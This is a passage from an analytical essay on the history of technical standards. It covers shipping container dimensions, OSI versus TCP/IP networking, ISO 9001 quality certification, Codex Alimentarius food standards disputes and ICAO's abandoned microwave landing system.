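| Length | 10, 20, 30 and 40 ft | 45 ft added in 2005; 10 and 30 ft now rare |
| Height | 8 ft | 8½ ft added within about a decade and 9½ ft in the 1990s; 8 ft now rare |
| Maximum loaded weight of a 20-foot box | 20.3 tonnes | Raised in steps to 36 tonnes |

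Shipping containers could be made taller because a crane grips them by their top corners, whatever their height. They could also be made longer, since a 45-foot box has fittings at the same points as a 40-foot one and overhangs at the ends. Width is much harder to change because the guide rails in ships' holds, the lifting frames on cranes and the locks on lorries and railway wagons are all built for a box eight feet wide.

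The width also causes more trouble than the other dimensions. European companies stack goods on pallets measuring 0.8 by 1.2 metres. Two of these end to end, or three side by side, need 2.4 metres, but a standard container is only about 2.35 metres wide inside. Loaders have to turn one row of pallets sideways, which wastes about 35 centimetres of width. A 20-foot box then holds 11 pallets, with nearly a quarter of its floor empty. A 40-foot box holds 25 at most, but would hold 30 if it were slightly wider.

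The committees had taken the eight-foot width from American road rules. In 1982 Congress raised the limit on main roads to 8½ feet, so the original reason for the width lapsed 14 years after ISO published the standard. In the late 1980s ISO's committee discussed a second series of containers, 8½ feet wide and about 49 feet long. Countries that had recently paid for container ports objected, as did some with narrow roads, and ISO never adopted the wider series. In 2003 the European Commission proposed a box that would take two pallets side by side, but that failed too.

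The wider box might not have been better for everyone. A ship that carries 24 standard boxes side by side on deck has room for only 22 boxes that are 8½ feet wide. With 40-foot lengths, each row across the ship would hold 660 European pallets instead of 600, a gain of 10 percent. But much ocean cargo travels as loose cartons, which fill the full width of a box, and with two fewer boxes a row would hold 2 or 3 percent fewer of them. Given the cost of new cranes and ships, the case for changing looks weak, at least on long routes.

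The operators who most wanted wider boxes got them without changing the standard. On short European routes, many use containers with thinner walls that extend a few centimetres beyond the corner fittings and fit two pallets side by side. American railways carry domestic containers 53 feet long and 8½ feet wide, with lifting points in the same positions as on a 40-foot box. Warehouses near the ports move goods from ocean containers into these larger ones. The extra handling costs money every time, but it spares everyone else from buying new equipment.

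The committee specified about the right amount of detail. The width and the positions of the fittings had to be standard because other people's equipment depends on them. ISO left the walls and contents open enough that refrigerated boxes and liquid tanks could use the same frame. The 10- and 30-foot lengths turned out to be mostly unnecessary, but they did little harm because nobody had to build them.

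### A network standard without users

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. IBM and the national telephone monopolies were each building networks around their own designs. In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed that ISO write standards to connect any computer to any other. This became the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) programme, which also produced the X.509 certificate. The historian Andrew Russell recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) how OSI gained the support of nearly every important government and computer company but still lost to the Internet.

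The committee began with a plan for the whole system, a reference model called ISO 7498 that divides communication into seven layers, each relying on the one below. The bottom layer covers cables and signals. The third finds a route across several networks, and the fourth checks that the data has arrived. The top three manage the exchange between two programs, convert data formats and provide services such as email. ISO published the model in 1984, and its committees then wrote protocols (the detailed rules for exchanging messages) for the layers, often before anyone had a working product.

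Telephone and computer engineers disagreed throughout the project about how a network should carry data. The telephone engineers wanted it to set up a path before sending data, as it would for a telephone call. The computer engineers wanted it to send each packet separately, with no path set in advance. The two groups had worked together since early in the programme, when ISO allied itself with the ITU's telecommunication committee. Neither could overrule the other, so they put both designs into OSI. The protocol for the fourth layer came in five versions, partly for the same reason.

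OSI included both the telephone engineers' and the computer engineers' approaches, which made the standards longer without making products compatible. Britain's official purchasing guide favoured the first approach and the American guide favoured the second, so two systems could both follow OSI and still be unable to connect directly. The standards described every option in detail but did not specify which one all users needed to adopt.

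Governments tried to create a market for OSI by mandating it. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce required federal agencies, starting in August 1990, to buy computers that supported OSI. But an agency could satisfy the rule by buying OSI software and go on using something else. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost all governments outside the United States actively opposed the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology.

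Most of them instead used TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet runs. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974, and the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for its development. By the mid-1990s it was the de facto standard for computer networks worldwide, though people who took part still disagree about why.

Some people blame OSI's excessive detail. TCP/IP has no separate layers for managing an exchange or converting formats, and leaves those jobs to each application. *OSI*, a post on a Harvard blog, describes OSI's extra layers as a "poster child for unhelpful complexity". But a company could have left out features it did not need, so complexity mattered mainly because it made products late and expensive.

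The procedure was slow. Each text had to pass through four stages, hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and delegates argued over whether a sentence should contain "will" or "should". Russell also describes IBM's representatives steering the discussion to suit their company. OSI's first chairman, Charles Bachman, had already said in 1978 that "the organizational problem alone is incredible".

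OSI's process was open, and Russell argues that this openness made it fail, because anyone with an interest could join and nobody could settle the arguments. TCP/IP owed its start to an order from above. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, and contractors had to adopt the new one or lose their connection. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) contrasts OSI's "formalized, top-down" process with the internet engineers' motto of "rough consensus and running code". OSI was hardly top-down, but the description of the internet engineers is fair, since they did test their protocols in use.

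Price is another explanation. Manufacturers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time. ARPA had paid to have TCP/IP software included in a popular version of the Unix operating system, so many universities already had it. An IBM engineer told Russell that OSI was more complete but expensive, whereas with TCP/IP "you just have to load it". Price can't be the whole explanation, though, because by the late 1980s a free package called ISODE provided OSI's upper layers. Many of the people who tried it ran it on top of TCP/IP.

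In *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, the engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) thought Russell had paid too much attention to the standards process, and gave more weight to TCP/IP's head start in users. The resulting network effect must have been powerful by 1990, but it explains the earlier years less well. The internet's publicly funded American backbone did not admit commercial traffic until 1992. For most of the 1980s, businesses that wanted to connect with each other therefore had good reason to choose OSI, but they mostly waited because there were few OSI products to buy.

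Lateness therefore seems the best single explanation for OSI's failure, with the others contributing to it. Detail and procedure delayed OSI's products, and free TCP/IP software gave people something to use in the meantime. By the time the American mandate took effect, most of the installed base used TCP/IP. A large customer can tip a market towards a new standard, but only if products that implement it are available.

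TCP/IP's quick start also left it with addresses that were too short. They are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, far too few for a worldwide network of telephones and household devices. OSI's equivalent protocol had longer addresses. In 1992 several leaders of the internet's standards bodies recommended considering it as a replacement, and hundreds of engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker, who sat on one of the bodies involved, called that a "gross mischaracterization" in *OSI* (2013). He says the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leadership chose it before the evaluation had finished.

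The internet engineers designed their own replacement for IPv4, called IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses. A device that has only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so network operators have had to run both or translate between them. IPv6 carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, seventeen years after it was defined, and by 2025 only about half of Google's users connected over it. A slower committee might have avoided this problem, but OSI's longer addresses did not help it attract users.

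Parts of OSI are still in use. Large internet providers use one of its routing protocols inside their networks, and engineers still talk about "layer 3" and "layer 7". ISO also still lists the 1994 edition of the reference model in its catalogue.

### ISO 9001 and the management of quality

ISO 9001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality, whatever it makes. Its first edition, in 1987, drew heavily on a British standard, which in turn drew on the rules of military purchasers. An army can't test every shell it buys, so it checks how the supplier runs the factory. ISO extended the idea to all kinds of business. An outside auditor checks that the company has procedures for tasks such as training staff and dealing with faulty products, and that people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

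| Edition | Main changes | Time allowed for existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | First text, in three versions for different kinds of company | |
| 1994 | More emphasis on preventing faults | |
| 2000 | One version for everyone, organised around a company's processes | 3 years |
| 2008 | Clarifications | 2 years |
| 2015 | Attention to risk; a structure shared with other management standards | 3 years |
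| 2026 | Quality culture and ethical behaviour; risks treated separately from opportunities | 3 years |

The early editions specified too much paperwork. They required written procedures under most of their twenty headings, which suited a factory better than a hotel or a law firm. The 2000 edition cut the compulsory procedures to six. In 2015 ISO removed those six and the compulsory quality manual, and let companies decide which documents they needed. In *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, a column for makers of medical devices, Marcelo Trevino sums up the direction since 2000 as "less prescription, more accountability for outcomes".

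The basic approach has not changed through the revisions. Companies still have to audit themselves, correct the causes of faults and have senior managers review the results, as they did in 1987. An outside body still certifies the company's system rather than its products.

ISO (2026) announced the sixth edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. The certification company DNV, in *ISO 9001 revision*, calls the changes moderate and less extensive than those of 2015. For example, leaders must now promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour, and an annex of guidance is much longer. ANSI, the American member of ISO, says in *ISO 9001:2026* that companies with an effective system won't need to rebuild it completely.

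Everyone moves to the new edition on the same timetable. Global ACI (2026), the international body for the organisations that accredit certifiers, has given those organisations until 31 March 2027 to be ready. From 31 March 2028 certifiers may issue new certificates only to the 2026 edition, and certificates to the 2015 edition lapse after 30 September 2029. A company can delay the change until 2029, but it can't keep the old standard in use after that. The players in the laboratory experiments had no such common date, and no port could have imposed one on other people's containers.

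Companies tend to convert to a new edition late. At the end of 2016, fifteen months after the 2015 edition appeared, fewer than a tenth of certificates had moved to it. The change of 2000 also caused a brief fall in the number of certificates, from about 560,000 at the end of 2002 to about 500,000 a year later, just after the deadline. By the end of 2004 the total had reached about 660,000. Most of the companies that dropped out had probably been slow to convert, or new ones quickly replaced them.

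Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted 1,611,729 valid certificates covering about 2.4 million sites at the end of 2025. It also counted, for the first time, certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that follows the same pattern.

The trend is harder to determine than the total. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows a rise from 837,978 certificates in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. But James Kline notes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that the 2023 survey lacked data from China's certification body. China had 651,851 certificates in 2024, which leaves about 822,000 for the rest of the world, slightly fewer than the 2023 total. This comparison is rough because the 2023 total may include some Chinese certificates. ISO (2017) had already warned that its counts fluctuate with the number of participating certifiers.

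With this many certificates, even a modest revision is expensive. If each one required $3,000 of training, rewriting and extra audit time, the move to the 2026 edition would cost about $4.8 billion. The true cost could be much higher or lower, since a small workshop may need only a day or two of work and a multinational has hundreds of sites to prepare. Certificate holders pay nearly all of it. Certifiers and trainers earn money from the change (DNV offers seven courses on the new edition), so they have less reason to resist a revision than certificate holders do.

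A standard becomes harder to revise once a law depends on its text. Medical device makers follow ISO 13485, an offshoot of ISO 9001 with its own committee. In 2016 that committee declined to adopt the structure that other management standards share, and Trevino thinks regulators felt safe building on the standard because of this stability. The US Food and Drug Administration has since written the 2016 edition into its rules. If ISO publishes a new edition, the agency must either go through years of rule-making to adopt it or keep enforcing the old text. The ISO committee therefore has to consider whether the agency is willing to write another rule before deciding on a revision. Similar pressure may partly explain Tamura's finding that Japanese standards cited in law were rarely withdrawn.

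Certification is popular, but it is unclear whether it improves quality. Certified companies often do better than others, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Iñaki Heras and colleagues tested this in 2002 with 800 companies in Spain's Basque Country, half of them certified. The certified companies were more profitable, but they had been so before certification, and the researchers found no sign that certification had improved their performance.

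A later American study, published in 2010, was more favourable. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly a thousand Californian companies, some that had adopted ISO 9001 and similar ones that had not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. But matching companies on size and industry can't rule out differences in how well they were run, a serious weakness in a study of a management standard.

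Faster growth may also come from the certificate itself. In a 2006 study of American factories, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found that factories grew faster after certification, but that operational improvements did not explain the faster growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it hard to judge their suppliers. This suggests that a certificate helps mainly by reassuring customers, which is a benefit if it saves each of them an inspection. That reassurance could also help explain why the standard has lasted, since a supplier can't easily drop a certificate that its customers ask for, whether or not it improves the product.

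ISO's quality standards may also hinder innovation. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman studied twenty years of patents in the paint and photography industries. As companies gained more certificates under these standards, a larger share of their inventions built on what they already knew. That is useful in a stable industry, but less so in one facing a major change in technology, as photography was with the move to digital.

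None of these studies shows directly that certified companies sell fewer faulty products. The most notorious certification failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certifier had approved its quality system under European law. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

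## Case histories from food: Codex Alimentarius

Food standards have little of the network effect that keeps shipping containers eight feet wide, because a tin of sardines doesn't have to work with other products. If early food standards have been hard to change, there must be other reasons, which for Codex include its drafting procedure and, since 1995, trade law.

### Eight steps

Codex committees draft standards, and the Commission, the assembly of all the members, adopts them. Traill, Bedouin and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius and Other FAO and WHO Food Standards*, describe the procedure in a review for Codex's parent agencies, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). It has eight steps:

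1. The Commission decides that it wants a standard and chooses a committee to write it.
2. The secretariat or the committee arranges a first draft, taking account of advice from independent scientists.
3. Members and observers, such as trade associations, comment on the draft.
4. The committee considers the comments and may amend the text.
5. The Commission or its executive committee reviews the draft.
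6. Members and observers comment again.
7. The committee revises the text again.
8. The Commission adopts the standard or sends it back.

At Step 5 the Commission can skip the second round of comments. It can also hold a finished text at Step 8 for years without adopting or rejecting it.

*Codex Alimentarius*, a short history by Randell, an FAO official, traces the Codex drafting procedure to a committee on milk standards that began work in 1958, five years before the Codex Commission first met. Step 2 of the procedure still gives the International Dairy Federation, founded in 1903, a special role in drafts on milk products. Leprêtre, who writes on food law, reports that in 2025 New Zealand and the United States offered to help examine whether that role was still relevant.

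### Recipes for single foods

Early food laws mostly aimed to stop fraud, such as watering milk, and chemists judged a food's purity by its composition. Between 1897 and 1911, experts in Austria-Hungary compiled the Codex Alimentarius Austriacus, a collection of standards and descriptions for many foods. It was not law, but courts used it to decide what a food had to be. In the 1950s the Austrian Hans Frenzel campaigned for a European version, and a council started work on one in 1958. According to Randell, the council had little money and could not settle its disputes over individual foods. In 1960 the council turned to the WHO. The new worldwide Codex took over its work, kept the name and, at first, also wrote a detailed standard for each food.

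Such recipes were meant to help buyers, who can't see whether a barrel of honey contains syrup, and exporters, who had to meet a different legal definition in each country. But a recipe is a design-based standard, so it can exclude safe products along with fraudulent ones. For example, if a jam standard sets a minimum sugar content, a low-sugar jam can't be sold as jam.

Codex has always covered more than the composition of particular foods. *Sixty years of standard setting*, by Cahill, Wearne and Heilandt, lists additives, labelling, hygiene and methods of analysis among Codex's first priorities, alongside foods such as chocolate, fruit juice and honey. Standards for particular foods still accumulated, and by 1994, according to FAO, Codex had 237 of them, as well as 41 codes of practice and 3,274 limits on pesticide residues.

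### The turn to general rules

In March 1991, officials from 79 countries met in Rome to discuss the future of food standards. Their recommendations, which FAO published, amount to a criticism of overly detailed standards. Delegates agreed that standards should concentrate on health and safety. They thought Codex should regulate matters such as styles, pack types, sizes and defects only in "very special circumstances", because such rules could become trade barriers. They also asked the Commission to review its existing standards and remove detail where appropriate.

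Their main remedy was what Codex calls a horizontal approach, in which one committee sets the rules on a subject for all foods. Previously, the committee for each type of food had proposed its own list of permitted additives. If scientists lowered the safe intake of a preservative that forty standards allowed, Codex might have to amend all forty. With a general standard, it could amend a single text, which would also cover foods without their own standard.

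Codex adopted its first general standards for additives and for contaminants in 1995. It also rewrote its hygiene principles around a system in which producers identify the points where they can control hazards. Lupien (1999), in *Response to the 1991 Joint FAO/WHO Conference on Food Standards*, reported that the Commission had mostly met the targets in its plan for 1993 to 1998. He directed the FAO division that housed the Codex secretariat, so he was judging his own organization's work. The shift to general standards had started before the conference, since the general labelling standard dates from 1985.

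Codex also merged some of its standards for particular foods. In 1999 a single standard for vegetable oils replaced separate ones for soya bean, sunflower, maize and several other oils, and in 2005 another replaced the separate standards for fruit juices. By 2002 four of its eleven committees on particular foods had adjourned. The total number of standards fell much less than these changes suggest. Veggeland and Borgen (2002), in *Changing the Codex*, still counted more than 200 standards for particular foods. Cheddar, Edam and Gouda each still have their own standard, first adopted in 1966 and revised since.

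General rules have also been slow to replace the old lists. In 2023, thirty-two years after the Rome conference, the Commission adopted a new standard for baby formula and still had to arrange for text from the additives committee to replace the standard's own list.

At the same meeting, the Commission amended its 1981 standard for canned baby foods by deleting a single paragraph, on introducing beetroot and spinach at twelve weeks of age. According to the report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023), one observer called the whole standard "not fit for purpose" and wanted the Commission to revoke it, because an amendment would make it look up to date. The chairperson replied that a review of all the committee's standards was already on the agenda.

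### The change in 1995

Before 1995 each government chose whether to accept a Codex standard. Veggeland and Borgen describe a "gentleman's club" in which countries let standards pass even when they disliked them and had no intention of following them. This did them little harm because the standards didn't bind anyone.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) came into being on 1 January 1995, along with an agreement on food safety measures. The agreement requires members to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the source of those standards. Rules that conform to Codex are presumed lawful. A country may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification. A companion agreement on technical regulations, which covers matters such as product names, requires governments to base their regulations on relevant international standards unless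 these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

These agreements covered existing standards as well as new ones, and no one voted again on the old texts. Delegates who had let a clause pass because it was only advice might now find a trading partner citing it against them. The Rome conference foresaw this in 1991, while the agreement was still a draft, and this was one reason it wanted the old standards reviewed. It also noted that countries might have to justify departing from a standard whether or not they had accepted it. In 2005, as Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy notes, Codex abolished the acceptance procedure.

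Governments began to take Codex meetings more seriously. The 1989 meeting of the committee on general principles had 62 delegates from 23 countries, none of them from a foreign ministry. The 2001 meeting had 193 delegates from 57 countries, including 14 from foreign ministries. It dealt with unusually contentious questions about scientific risk, which may explain some of the increase.

Traill and colleagues concluded that legal recognition has made Codex more relevant but "has inevitably made compromise more difficult". In their survey, 90 percent of high-income countries rated its speed below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 24 percent of low-income ones. The survey can't show that legal recognition in 1995 slowed Codex down, since nobody had asked the same question before.

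Ignoring a standard could now be expensive. In 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29 to set limits for growth hormones in beef, over the opposition of the EU, which banned meat from cattle treated with such hormones. The WTO ruled against the ban in 1998, and the following year the United States put punitive duties on European goods worth about $117 million a year. The EU lost because it had not supported its ban with an adequate risk assessment; departing from Codex was not enough by itself. But a country that follows Codex does not have to produce such an assessment.

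Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, argues that Codex standards "strip national regulators of their discretion" although they are not binding. That is too strong for food safety, since the WTO's SPS Agreement allows stricter rules that are supported by scientific evidence. But gathering that evidence takes scientists and money, so poorer countries have less discretion in practice.

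### The sardine dispute

The best-known test of an old Codex text concerned which fish could be called sardines. Codex adopted its standard for canned sardines in 1978 and revised it in 1995. The standard covers 21 species and reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European and North African waters. Canners can sell the others as "X sardines", where X is a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name, "in accordance with the law and custom" of the country of sale.

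The European rule was stricter. Regulation 2136/89, which applied from January 1990, allowed only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru cans a Pacific species on the Codex list, *Sardinops sagax*, and its exporters could not call it "sardines" in Europe, even with "Peruvian" or "Pacific" in front. In March 2001, Peru began a WTO case against the European Communities, as the EU was called at the WTO (USTR, *Trade Description of Sardines*).

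The European side argued that its regulation predated the 1995 agreement, but the WTO panel held that this didn't matter because the regulation was still in force, according to Japan's trade ministry (METI 2003). The European side also argued that few countries had accepted the Codex standard, Just Food reported. It argued too that nobody had shown that Codex adopted the standard by consensus, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a standard could count under the agreement without consensus.

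The European side also read "the common name of the species" as a separate option, which would let a country require a name without the word "sardines". The panel read the phrase as one of the possible values of X. This grammatical ambiguity had done little harm while the standard was only advice, but in this dispute it could have decided whether Peru could use the word.

The European Communities' last defence was that shoppers would be misled. The panel had required the European side to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable. In its report of 26 September, *European Communities* (2002), the Appellate Body said this was a mistake, and that Peru had to prove the standard was effective and appropriate. It found that Peru had done so, because a label that adds a country or species to "sardines" tells shoppers that the fish is different. The European rule contradicted the standard, so it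 could not be based on it, and the European Communities lost.

In 2003 the European Union changed its regulation to let canners sell other species as "sardines" if the label also gave the scientific name. The correction cost little because no one had to replace any equipment. Canners of *Sardina pilchardus* lost the most, because they no longer had the sole right to the word.

The ruling shows that a clause agreed as advice in 1978 could decide a legal case 24 years later. It is weaker evidence that Codex standards have become rigid, because the clause allowed many species and several kinds of name, and it was the stricter European rule that had to change.

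### Thirteen years on baby formula

Follow-up formula is a milk product for children who have outgrown infant formula. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) traces the Codex standard for it to a Swiss draft of 1975, which Codex adopted in 1987. New Zealand proposed a revision in 2010, and the Commission adopted it on 28 November 2023. The first version lasted 36 years, and revising it took about 13 years, compared with 12 for the original drafting.

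The 1987 standard treated children from six months to three years as one group. The new one has separate parts for older infants and for children over one. For older infants, the old minimum for protein is now the maximum. The 1987 standard required 3.0 to 5.5 grams per 100 kilocalories, and the new one requires 1.8 to 3.0 grams.

*The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) follows three main disputes through the committee's records, including one over protein. Some participants wanted a lower maximum because too much protein strains infants' kidneys, while dairy interests defended a higher one. Others opposed cutting the minimum too far, because the research supporting a cut was done on European infants, and children elsewhere may get little protein from other food.

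The second dispute was over sugar. Some delegations wanted to keep sweet-tasting ingredients out of products for young children, while others said "sweet-tasting" was too subjective to enforce.

Labelling caused the most trouble. Companies often sell infant formula, follow-up formula and toddler milk under one brand, numbered 1, 2 and 3, which helps them promote infant formula in places that ban advertising it. Kenya and Tanzania reported that similar labels had led people to give infants the wrong product. The committee at first agreed to ban this "cross-promotion" by name. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term, and in 2019 several countries that had supported the ban agreed to drop the word "in the spirit of compromise". The text instead prohibits specific images, statements and numbers that link the products.

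By March 2023 the remaining arguments were about the title, the structure and a three-paragraph preamble. Nine countries recorded reservations about the preamble, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 43rd Session* (2023). The United States objected to a paragraph referring to the WHO's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which the delegation feared "may be interpreted as inconsistent with international trade obligations". The reference would probably have mattered much less before 1995.

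A negotiation this long favours those who can afford to keep attending. The committee met eleven times between 2009 and 2019. Silva and colleagues found that 134 of Codex's 189 members went to at least one meeting, but only 37 went to nine or more. Boatwright and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2019 the food industry supplied 28.5 percent of the people in national delegations, and health ministries supplied 21.9 percent. These attendance figures do not show that industry caused the delay, and companies also had reasons to want a new standard.

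The delay probably did the most harm to children in countries that relied on the old text. Many poorer countries copy Codex standards word for word into their laws, and any that copied this one would have required more protein than Codex now allows for older infants. The harm is hard to measure, because it depends on how strictly each country enforced the rule and what else the children ate. Richer countries could write their own rules in the meantime, as the EU did for infants under one.

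Sales of these products boomed while the committee was talking, so it ended up regulating a much larger market than it had started with. Some campaigners thought toddler milk unnecessary and did not want a standard that might legitimise it. One observer told the Commission that it had opposed the standard for this reason but accepted that the growing market now needed one. The EU has no comparable rules for children over one, and the manufacturers' association wants it to adopt the Codex rules for that age group, according to NutraIngredients' *Codex sets global standards for child formula* (2024).

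### Votes on growth promoters

The formula committee eventually reached agreement, but Codex never agreed on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The joint expert committee of FAO and WHO had judged that low residues in meat were safe, and the United States wanted limits that would help its exporters. The EU had banned growth promoters since 1996, including in imported meat, and it opposed the limits, as did China, India and Russia.

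The proposed limits stayed at Step 8 from 2010, and mediation in 2011 failed. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records three votes, in which members decided 92 to 41 to use a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to proceed and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven members abstained (FAO 2012), so fewer than half of those taking part voted for adoption. The limit for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram.

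The opponents' objections were mostly about what consumers wanted rather than the safety data, so an expert committee couldn't settle the disagreement with another study. Under the old custom, the EU might have let the limits pass and kept its ban. After 1995, an adopted limit could help an exporter challenge the ban at the WTO, so exporters also had more to gain from adoption.

Consensus still held in other areas of Codex's work. The same session adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues without a comparable fight. Contested votes also predated the WTO. The Commission voted down hormone limits in 1991, although by then members knew that the trade agreement was coming. Codex could also avoid a vote by waiting. It held the limits for a hormone that increases cows' milk yield at Step 8 for 17 years, then sent them back for scientific review in 2012.

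Traill and colleagues proposed in 2002 that any vote should require a two-thirds majority. Codex kept its simple majority rule, which decided all three of its main votes on growth promoters. The last was on zilpaterol, a drug for cattle (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed for two-thirds |
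|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 53% | 42 |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 51% | 91 |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 64% | 92 |

A two-thirds rule would have blocked all three. Codex would have adopted fewer standards that large markets reject, but a minority could have blocked any limit, however good the evidence for it.

After the ractopamine vote, the EU said that standards must be "universally accepted" to be universally applicable. Both the EU and China kept their bans. The new limits still had some effect. Taiwan, which the United States had been pressing to admit beef containing traces of the drug, did so within months and used the Codex figure. But access to a large market could matter more to producers than a Codex limit. In 2019 the American meat company Tyson announced that it would stop accepting pigs raised on ractopamine so that it could sell more pork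 to China.

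## Case histories from civil aviation: ICAO

An airliner may cross half a dozen countries in a day, and its crew can't change the radio or the altimeter at each border. Aviation standards therefore have strong network effects, which food standards mostly lack. ICAO's members must also follow its standards or report that they differ, so ICAO seems better placed than ISO to move everyone to a new technology. In 1978 it chose a replacement for the world's standard landing aid, but in 1995 it gave up trying to make the switch.

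### How an aircraft finds a runway in fog

The instrument landing system (ILS) guides an aircraft with two radio signals. A transmitter beyond the far end of the runway, the localizer, marks the centreline, and another beside the runway marks a path that descends at about 3 degrees. Each transmitter sends two overlapping beams with different tones, and the aircraft is on course when its receiver picks up both tones equally. Beacons or distance-measuring equipment show the aircraft's distance from the runway. It should be about 1,600 feet up when it is five nautical miles from touchdown.

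Category I installations, the least demanding, guide an aircraft down to 200 feet, where the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing. Category II goes down to 100 feet. Category III allows an automatic landing in very thick fog.

ILS was first demonstrated commercially in 1939 and became an ICAO standard in 1949, according to *Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's Microwave Landing System* (Staats, 1978). Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's spending auditor. According to his report, ILS has only 40 channels, which limits how many systems can operate in a crowded area, and snow, hills and buildings distort its signals. It also offers only one straight path. Mountains ruled out ILS at Valdez in Alaska, for example, because aircraft there had to descend at more than 6 degrees.

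Other aircraft can also bend the beam. *MLS* (Evans, 2003) describes a crew practising an automatic landing at London's Gatwick airport on a clear day. An aircraft ahead turned off the runway, and its tail crossed the localizer beam. The autopilot banked steeply just above the ground, and the crew took over in time.

The microwave landing system (MLS) avoids most of these problems. One narrow beam sweeps from side to side and another sweeps up and down. The receiver uses the time between passes to calculate the aircraft's angle from the runway. This works even far from the centreline, so a pilot can fly a curved or steep approach. MLS has 200 channels, and its much higher frequencies avoid interference from broadcast radio.

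### A replacement with a deadline

ICAO set out its requirements for a new landing system in 1972, and five countries developed designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *National Plan for Development of the Microwave Landing System* (1978) records that ICAO chose the joint American and Australian design on 19 April 1978. The same meeting recommended protecting the existing instrument landing system (ILS) at international airports until 1995 instead of 1985. Under a later schedule, international runways were to have the microwave landing system (MLS) by 1 January 1998, and ILS would leave international service by 2000.

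Staats warned in 1978 that the FAA had not shown the benefits of MLS, and that users expected their existing equipment to meet all but the most demanding needs through the 1990s. The estimated cost then rose sharply. GAO's *Microwave Landing Systems* (1988) estimated that 1,250 ground systems would cost the FAA about $1.6 billion. Civilian aircraft owners would have to spend about $5.1 billion more on MLS equipment than on ILS equipment.

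| Estimate | Cost to the FAA | Cost to US civilian aircraft owners | Prices used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $280 million | $510 million | 1977 |
| 1988 | $1.6 billion | $5.1 billion more than ILS | Those expected in each year of purchase |
| 1992 | $2.6 billion, including development | Up to $181,200 per airliner | 1991 |

The estimates use different years' prices, but inflation can't explain most of the tenfold rise in owners' costs. In the 1988 estimate, owners would have paid at least three-quarters of the extra cost. Their true share was higher, because the FAA would have had to replace many old ILS transmitters anyway.

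The programme also ran late. The FAA ordered its first MLS units in 1984, with installation due to begin in January 1986. Software problems delayed the first unit by 27 months, and Congress refused to pay for a second batch. GAO later noted that the FAA had terminated the first contract "for cause".

Meanwhile, ILS improved. In 1985, localizers with solid-state electronics averaged 8,897 hours between equipment failures, compared with 5,337 for those with vacuum tubes. Airports could install better transmitters without asking airlines to change anything, because the receivers depended on the signal and not on the electronics that produced it. The FAA also made room for more systems by giving both ends of a runway the same frequency. Air traffic had grown less than expected, and the number of flights that might have used precision guidance to land in 1980 was about half the 1969 forecast.

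By the early 1990s satellite navigation had become an alternative to MLS. A satellite receiver could guide an aircraft for the whole flight, and one satellite-based system could serve every runway at an airport, while each MLS normally served one end of one runway. But the civilian GPS signal was accurate only to about 100 meters, so it needed corrections before aircraft could use it to land in fog. According to GAO's *Airspace System* (1992), airlines were already buying satellite equipment for navigation, and several told its auditors they would not buy MLS as well.

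A common deadline stops users from waiting for each other only if they believe it will hold, and few airlines had reason to believe that the 1998 deadline would. ICAO had already moved the date for protecting ILS. The deadline covered only about 160 runway ends in the United States, and the FAA planned to keep ILS running domestically until about 2015. An airline that missed the deadline could therefore still land almost everywhere it flew within the country.

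On 2 June 1994 the FAA stopped developing MLS for Category II and III landings. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Air Force Microwave Landing System* (1994) quotes the FAA's view that continuing was "not an economically sound strategy". By then the US Air Force had committed $168.5 million to its own MLS programme. Australian Aviation noted that the FAA acted a year before ICAO was due to choose between MLS and GPS. American civil and military orders were expected to make up about 80 percent of MLS ground systems worldwide, so the decision removed most of the market.

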